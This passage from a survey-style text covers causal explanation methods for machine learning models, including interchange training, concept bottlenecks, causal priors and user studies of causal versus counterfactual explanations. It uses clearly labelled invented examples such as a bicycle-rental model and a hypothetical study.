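In the main image task, each input is a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit is a pointer that determines which of the other three is the answer: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6 and the bottom right for 7 to 9. The hypothesised algorithm reads all four digits and then follows the pointer. The training grids left out certain digits in certain positions, such as a 1 in the top right, but the test grids included them.

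| Training | Correct answers on test grids | Interchange accuracy on test grids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Extra grids made by swapping digits between positions | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange training without copying between positions | 0.09% | 16.88% |

Interchange training did not reduce accuracy, since all four networks got more than 99% of the training grids right. But the last row shows that the algorithm alone was not enough. The method succeeded only when the researchers also copied activations from one position to another, which adds the assumption that a 1 means the same thing wherever it appears. This copying also exposes the network to combinations missing from the training grids. Swapping digits in the images does the same and worked nearly as well.

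Their experiment with BERT gives clearer evidence that the network's steps changed. It used the sentences about bakers and bread, on which BERT had only partly followed the hypothesised algorithm. After training on extra sentence pairs, BERT's answers were all correct, but its interchange accuracy was very low. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100% when the researchers placed the variable in the sixth layer or later.

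Interchange training worked less well on a third task, in which a network turned commands into movements on a grid. For directions left out of the training examples, interchange training alone produced the right movements 0.26% of the time. Adding classifiers trained to predict the algorithm's variables from the network's activations raised this to 14.72%.

### Predicting through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model has to predict a set of named concepts first and compute its answer from those. A typical objective is:

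error in the outcome + λ × error in the concepts

The concepts can also follow a causal graph, so that changing one updates the concepts it affects. In the invented CVs, where a degree raises both the score and seniority, switching "degree" from no to yes adds 10 points in an ordinary bottleneck and 25 in one with the graph. The second figure is how much higher the score would have been if the applicant had earned a degree. If the model failed to detect a degree listed on the CV, 25 points is the wrong correction, because the listed job history hasn't changed. Users therefore need to specify whether they are correcting the model's reading of the CV or asking how it would score the applicant if they had earned a degree.

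Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) note in *Intervening in Black Box* that bottlenecks often make a classifier less accurate, so they use the bottleneck only to repair an ordinary image classifier. They train a concept model to imitate the classifier on classes it often confuses, remove the concepts that contribute most to the mistakes, and train the classifier to imitate the corrected concept model. This raised accuracy by up to 2.64 percentage points on five image collections. However, a program chose which concepts to remove, using errors on labelled images, so although the repair worked, the gain does not show that the classifier now follows a person's causal account.

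Information about other attributes can also leak through a concept's probability. Suppose a model scores CVs using one concept, "experienced", and the score is 100 times the probability it assigns to that concept. It could assign 0.9 to experienced men and 0.8 to experienced women. Both count as a correct "yes", so the concept labels look almost perfect, but the men score 10 points more. An explanation would attribute the difference to experience.

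Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 prevents this kind of leakage. It also discards real differences in experience, which may reduce accuracy, and it doesn't help if the model mislabels experienced women as inexperienced more often than experienced men. A developer can check for leakage by replacing the predicted concepts with labels from people. If the scores of men and women with the same labels move closer together, the predictions contained information about something other than the concepts.

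### Training an explainer instead

Interchange training can also shape an explainer and leave the model alone. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, explain classifiers that combine images and text, such as one that labels memes as offensive. An encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final part, the head, turns these into a label. CAuSE feeds the same numbers to GPT-2, a small language model, which writes an explanation. During training, a copy of the head receives a summary of GPT-2's output and predicts a label from it. The objective adds up four terms:

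- the difference between GPT-2's text and explanations that people wrote or checked
- the difference between the labels from the original head and the copy
- the same difference after an interchange intervention on both heads
- the difference between the two heads' weights.

The classifier stays fixed, so it loses no accuracy. To test the explainer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues altered the encoder's numbers so that the classifier's label changed, then checked whether the explainer's label changed with it. They combined this agreement with the share of cases in which the explainer produced a usable label. Across four classifiers and three data sets, CAuSE scored higher than versions without the interchange term in 10 of 12 comparisons. Some scores were still low. For the VisualBERT classifier on questions about pictures, the combined score rose from 11% to 40%, and agreement reached only 27%.

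This test compares only labels, so an explanation can pass it by naming the right label while giving a false reason. The interchange term does not rule this out, because it applies to the two heads rather than to the meaning of the sentence. In one example, a classifier answered "yes" when asked whether a storm was going on, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this reveals a shortcut in the classifier. They may be right, but testing this would require colouring the picture and running the classifier again.

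Two people rated 150 explanations on how well they justified the prediction and gave CAuSE an average of 2.49 out of 5. Explanations from GPT-2 trained only to imitate the human texts got 2.29.

### A wrong belief becomes part of the model

A wrong causal prior in an explanation method affects the explanation but not the model. Training the model to follow that prior changes its predictions too, and removes the disagreement between model and prior that might have exposed the mistake. Kancheti and colleagues tried several slopes for the effect of cholesterol in a heart disease model, and the network matched each one. An explanation of that network would confirm whatever slope the expert had chosen.

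Lower accuracy can be a sign that a prior is wrong, but the drop is sometimes small. On data from a medical survey, a network that predicted how much care people would need was 86.27% accurate without a prior. Requiring race to have no direct effect lowered accuracy to 86.04%, and the worst of the deliberately wrong slopes lowered it to 83.40%. A developer who expected to lose a few points of accuracy for a more understandable model might accept that last drop without suspecting the prior.

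Removing a true arrow also distorts the model's estimates of the remaining effects. Suppose an expert wrongly believes that season affects bicycle rentals only through temperature, and deletes the arrow from season to rentals. Retraining then raises the slope for temperature back to 200, and the predictions are off by about 1,000 rentals on half the days.

Following a causal graph can make a model's predictions worse, even when the graph is correct. Russo and Toni let a network predict an outcome only from its causes, because the relationship between the outcome and its effects may be unstable. This is sensible for a model that has to work in new conditions. But in the breakfast example, such a network could not use the glucose reading to predict diabetes, so it would give every patient the same 15% chance.

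An expert can reduce the risk by stating only what she is sure of, such as that more exercise doesn't raise body weight. CREDO accepts a shape instead of an exact curve and searches for the slope that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. This search found the right value in a simulation with a true slope of 2, but accuracy was only slightly higher there (87.60%) than at a slope of 2.2 (87.30%), and the difference could easily be chance. The search can also bring back the correlation that the prior was meant to exclude. If nobody recorded the season in the bicycle city, the most accurate slope for temperature would be 200 rather than the causal 100.

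Some priors are rules for how a model should behave, not beliefs about the world. For example, a bank may require that race have no direct effect on its decisions, and if the model is less accurate as a result, that isn't evidence against the rule.

### Meeting the penalty in another way

A network can satisfy a constraint without doing what the person intended. Kancheti and colleagues trained a model of Boston house prices so that the proportion of Black residents had no direct effect, but, as with the altered census network, the model still treated groups unequally. The measured effect fell from 0.10 to 0.00, while the gap in favourable predictions between groups fell only from 0.86 to 0.66, presumably because other inputs carried much of the same information.

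A penalty on slopes can also miss a feature's effect. The curve 3t² − 2t³ rises from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1, but it is flat at both points. If t is a yes-or-no feature recorded as 0 or 1, a penalty on the slope at those values would miss the effect, even though switching the feature changes the output from 0 to 1. Kancheti and colleagues guard against this by measuring the learned effect at values across the feature's range. For a yes-or-no feature, switching it and comparing the outputs is simpler.

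Flexible alignment maps are less of a problem for interchange training, because researchers fix the location of each variable before training and no map can perform the computation for the network. But more than one mechanism can still produce a perfect score, and the match between network and algorithm may fail on new inputs. In the digit task, the network trained without copying between positions agreed with the algorithm on 99.47% of interchanges between training grids but 16.88% of interchanges between test grids.

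Developers should therefore test a trained structure with interventions they did not train on. If training penalised slopes, they can test the network by switching features from one value to another. They can also use new kinds of input, or leave one well-established belief out of training and check whether the network satisfies it anyway.

### When to train and when to explain afterwards

Training is the better choice when developers control the model and have a requirement they would insist on regardless of the data, such as a fairness rule. It also helps when the training data are scarce or differ from the cases the model will face, provided the causal knowledge comes from a more reliable source, such as an experiment.

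Training a model to follow the assumed structure can't replace an explanation of a decision that a model has already made. If a bank retrains its lending model to follow an approved causal graph, the new model may be easier to explain, but an applicant who was refused using the old model is entitled to an explanation of that decision. This training is also unsuitable for finding out what a network learned from data, because it changes the network that the researcher wanted to study.

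## Whether causal explanations help the people who read them

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be of no use to the person who reads it. User studies measure different kinds of benefit, and an explanation can provide one without the others:

- whether readers like the explanation, find it helpful or trust the model more
- whether they can predict what the model will do in new cases
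- whether they make better decisions of their own.

Predicting a model's output and making good decisions with it are different skills. The invented rental model, for example, forecasts 3,500 bicycle rentals for every 15-degree day, but the city averages 4,500 on such days in summer. A manager who understands the model can predict the 3,500 forecast, but to put out enough bicycles in summer, she also has to know that it is 1,000 too low on average.

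### Causal and counterfactual sentences

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured how much 127 people liked explanations of a simulated app's answers and how well they could predict those answers. The app uses a person's weight, gender, units drunk, drinking time and whether they have eaten to judge whether they are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. For 40 cases, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw the actual answer with a sentence about it. One group read causal sentences, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. Another read counterfactual sentences, for example that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted the app's answers for 40 new cases without feedback.

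| | Counterfactual | Causal | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 41 | 43 | 43 |
| Correct predictions over all 80 cases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, from 8 to 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but only by about four correct answers out of 80. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either other group's. The causal group also reported significantly less satisfaction and trust than the counterfactual group.

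This doesn't show that causal sentences are useless. If they really add 2.4 percentage points, a study would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The counterfactual sentences also gave a value on the other side of the limit, and their advantage may have come from that extra information rather than from the word "if".

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched the content of the two kinds of explanation more closely. One participant might read that Elliot was under the alcohol limit because he drank on a full stomach, and another that he would have been over it on an empty stomach. In the first experiment, 177 participants rated the counterfactual sentences more helpful than the causal ones but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In the second,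 participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the app's, and the counterfactual sentences improved their accuracy more than the causal ones did, a benefit that measuring only prediction would have missed.

In both studies, the causal explanation was just a sentence with "because" in it. Participants did not see a causal graph or causal Shapley values. Neither study included a list of feature scores, so we can't tell from these studies whether a causal sentence works better than a SHAP chart.

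Feature scores don't reliably improve decisions either. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) describes an experiment by Valerie Chen and colleagues in which people judged incomes from census data. People who saw a model's prediction with feature scores were less accurate on average than people who had no help from the model, though the difference may not be significant. Showing similar past cases did improve accuracy.

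People can also like explanations without acting on them. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that users valued a scheduling tool's explanations and spent more time looking at that part of the screen, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the tool's advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. Explanations can also make people follow bad advice. In an earlier study of a simulated insulin app, which Warren and colleagues describe, people who received rule-based explanations felt they understood the app better but predicted its behaviour no better than people without explanations. They also tended to follow the app's advice even when it was wrong.

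### Causal methods without a user study

Many explanation methods have never been tested with users. Warren and colleagues cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Of these papers, 21% included any user testing, and about 7% tested the specific properties of the proposed method.

Heskes and colleagues, Witter and colleagues, and Martin and Haufe also evaluated their causal versions of the Shapley value without readers. Bjøru and colleagues argue that their concept-based explanations are understandable because they use named concepts and have a causal interpretation. That is a good reason to expect readers to understand the explanations, but it isn't evidence that they do.

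To study Structural Causal Explanation, which turns a causal graph into a sentence, Zečević and colleagues surveyed 22 people about the causal structure of four everyday examples. They combined the answers in two ways. One took the most common graph. The other repeatedly added the arrow that people had chosen most often, so it could produce a graph that nobody drew. The answers formed a few clusters, but varied more when an example had more variables. Explanations from these graphs were much closer to what the researchers expected than explanations from graphs that algorithms had learned from data.

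This gives some support for asking people to provide the graph. But the survey measured what people believe about causes, not whether an explanation helped them. If the participants and the researchers share a mistaken belief, the resulting sentence will look right to both. Some participants also described feedback, in which treatment speeds up recovery and recovery then reduces treatment. The original algorithm requires a graph without cycles, so it can't represent this belief.

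### Language models in place of participants

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have used language models as participants instead. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, gave seven models tasks from Celar and Byrne's study. The models reproduced most of the human conclusions, but the results varied between models and depended on whether a model had access to its earlier answers.

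Kenny and colleagues adapted five older studies for 14 models. Their test of "human-machine teaching" had no new human participants and used the alcohol study's results for comparison. The models might already have learned the standard formula for blood alcohol, so the researchers replaced it with an invented rule and five features without meaningful names. Each model received five labelled examples and then answered 300 questions with each type of explanation.

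In the alcohol study, people did best with counterfactual explanations, second best with causal ones, and worst with none. Eight of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly, and 13 had a positive rank correlation with it. Because there are only six possible orders, guessing would give about two exact matches and seven positive correlations. The models did better than that, but they are trained on similar text and may share the same tendencies.

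The order of the explanations in the human study is uncertain, because the causal group did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. A second study with people might put the explanations in a different order, and the models' agreement with the first study would then be evidence against the models.

The amount of data also differed between conditions. Without an explanation, a model received five labelled cases. The causal version added to each case a sentence naming one feature as part of the reason for its label. The counterfactual version paired each case with an altered one that had the opposite label, making ten labelled cases. The models may have done better with counterfactuals simply because they had twice as many cases.

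Some of these altered cases were also hard to interpret. In one, changing the first feature from 0 to 1 also raised the third from 1.43 to 3.18 and the fifth from 0.74 to 0.80, because the researchers let the other features respond as their causal model required. The models did not receive the causal graph, so they had no direct way to tell which change had reversed the label.

Hiding the features' names was a sensible way to prevent a model from using a memorised formula. But it also removed any beliefs about what the features do, so the test can't show what happens when an explanation agrees or conflicts with such beliefs. Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models only alongside user studies.

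### When an explanation agrees with its reader

How much someone learns from an explanation depends on what they already know. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says she was just in Rome. Her answer is poor if Bob already knew about the trip. A causal explanation of a model can have the same fault, because part of it comes from a graph that the reader, or someone with similar beliefs, provided.

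An explanation can also seem better than it is when it matches what the reader expects. Bjøru and colleagues warn that people may find such explanations more understandable, and so prefer the ones that confirm their prior beliefs.

The rental model forecasts 2,000 more rentals than average for the 25-degree summer day, and causal Shapley values credit 500 of these to the season. The 500 comes only from the assumed effect of season on temperature. A manager who believes that summer attracts riders will find the figure reasonable, and may wrongly conclude that the model forecasts more rentals for a 15-degree day in summer than for one in winter. The manager could also mistake the 500 for the effect of the season in the city, which is 3,000 rentals.

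Readers may be least likely to catch such mistakes when they agree with the model. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes two studies in which participants often did not consider explanations in detail, especially when the AI's suggestion matched their own view. Misleading suggestions also easily persuaded participants without prior knowledge of AI to abandon correct answers. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations had little effect on trust when a system's decisions matched what users expected.

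Celar and Byrne's other experiments show how prior beliefs can help or hinder. Participants did better on alcohol limits than on the safety of unfamiliar chemicals in the first two experiments, where the AI's decisions and explanations were correct, but worse in the last two, where they were wrong. In the last two, participants also found the explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, so their knowledge may have partly protected them from false explanations. The two topics differ in more than familiarity, but we would expect this reversal if people relied on their own beliefs about alcohol.

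Even correct causal information can lead to worse decisions on familiar topics. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people four questions about health and personal finance. One question asked what a woman with type 2 diabetes should do when she feels shaky after a long run. (She has low blood sugar, so she should drink a can of regular soda.) For each question, participants received a causal diagram, the same information as text, or nothing. The researchers had designed the information to help people choose the right answer, but it had the opposite effect:

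| Information | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- |
| None | 61.6% |
| Text | 53.5% |
| Diagram | 50.1% |

People who read the text did worse if they said it partly matched their beliefs, and better if they said it did not match them at all. Perhaps a partial match encourages people to fill in the rest from their own beliefs. But the diagrams did not show this pattern, and the researchers classified the matches from comments that participants wrote after deciding, so the match may not have caused the difference.

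None of this information was about a machine learning model, but it suggests that a causal graph could help a new loan officer and hinder an experienced one. *How causal information affects decisions* found that causal information had no effect or reduced accuracy for people with more experience of a topic, while it could help people with less experience in some areas. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw only the relevant causal paths. An explanation may therefore work better without the parts of the graph that don't affect the reader's decision.

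### Testing where the reader and the model disagree

A prediction test can hide the problem if readers and the model agree on most of the questions. Suppose a reader knows the invented city well and expects the model to forecast its true averages. She will be right about some days and wrong about others:

| Day | Model's forecast | Reader's expectation | Question | Correct answer | Reader's answer |
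| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter, 5 °C | 1,500 | 1,500 | More than 3,000? | No | No |
| Summer, 25 °C | 5,500 | 5,500 | More than 4,000? | Yes | Yes |
| Winter, 15 °C | 3,500 | 2,500 | More than 3,000? | Yes | No |
| Summer, 15 °C | 3,500 | 4,500 | More than 4,000? | No | Yes |

A researcher could recruit 400 such readers and ask for their own forecasts first, to check that they hold these beliefs. All of them would then see the model's forecasts for several days at 5 and 25 degrees, which fit both the model and the readers' beliefs. The researcher would randomly assign 100 people to each of these groups:

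- no explanation
- a false explanation, which claims that the model adds 100 rentals per degree and 2,000 for summer
- causal Shapley values for the days shown
- the same values with a warning that changing only the season input never changes the forecast.

Everyone would answer 20 questions, five about each kind of day, with slightly different thresholds. Here are some invented results:

| Group | Rating out of 5 | Correct where reader and model agree | Correct where they disagree | Correct overall |
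| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | none | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| False explanation | 4.2 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Causal values | 4.2 | 96% | 30% | 63% |
| Causal values with warning | 3.6 | 90% | 80% | 85% |

The causal values would have made readers worse at predicting the model on days when their beliefs about it were wrong, even though ratings and overall accuracy would suggest a modest success. Readers would give the false explanation the same rating as the causal values, so the rating could not indicate accuracy. The warning would make the explanation less popular but much more informative.

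With 100 people per group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points on the disagreement questions, if individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points. The researcher should tell participants afterwards which explanation was false.

Another pair of questions would show whether readers confuse the model with the world. On a 15-degree day, how much does the forecast change if someone switches only the season input from winter to summer? How many more rentals does the city actually have on a 15-degree day in summer than on one in winter? The answers are 0 and 2,000. A reader who answers 2,000 to both has probably mistaken a fact about the city for a fact about the model.

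To test decisions, the researcher could ask how many bicycles to put out on a 15-degree summer day. The best answer is about 4,500, but a reader could give it by ignoring both the forecast and the explanation. The test therefore also needs days when the model is right and the reader's belief is wrong, such as days with a local event that the model has data on but the reader hasn't heard about.
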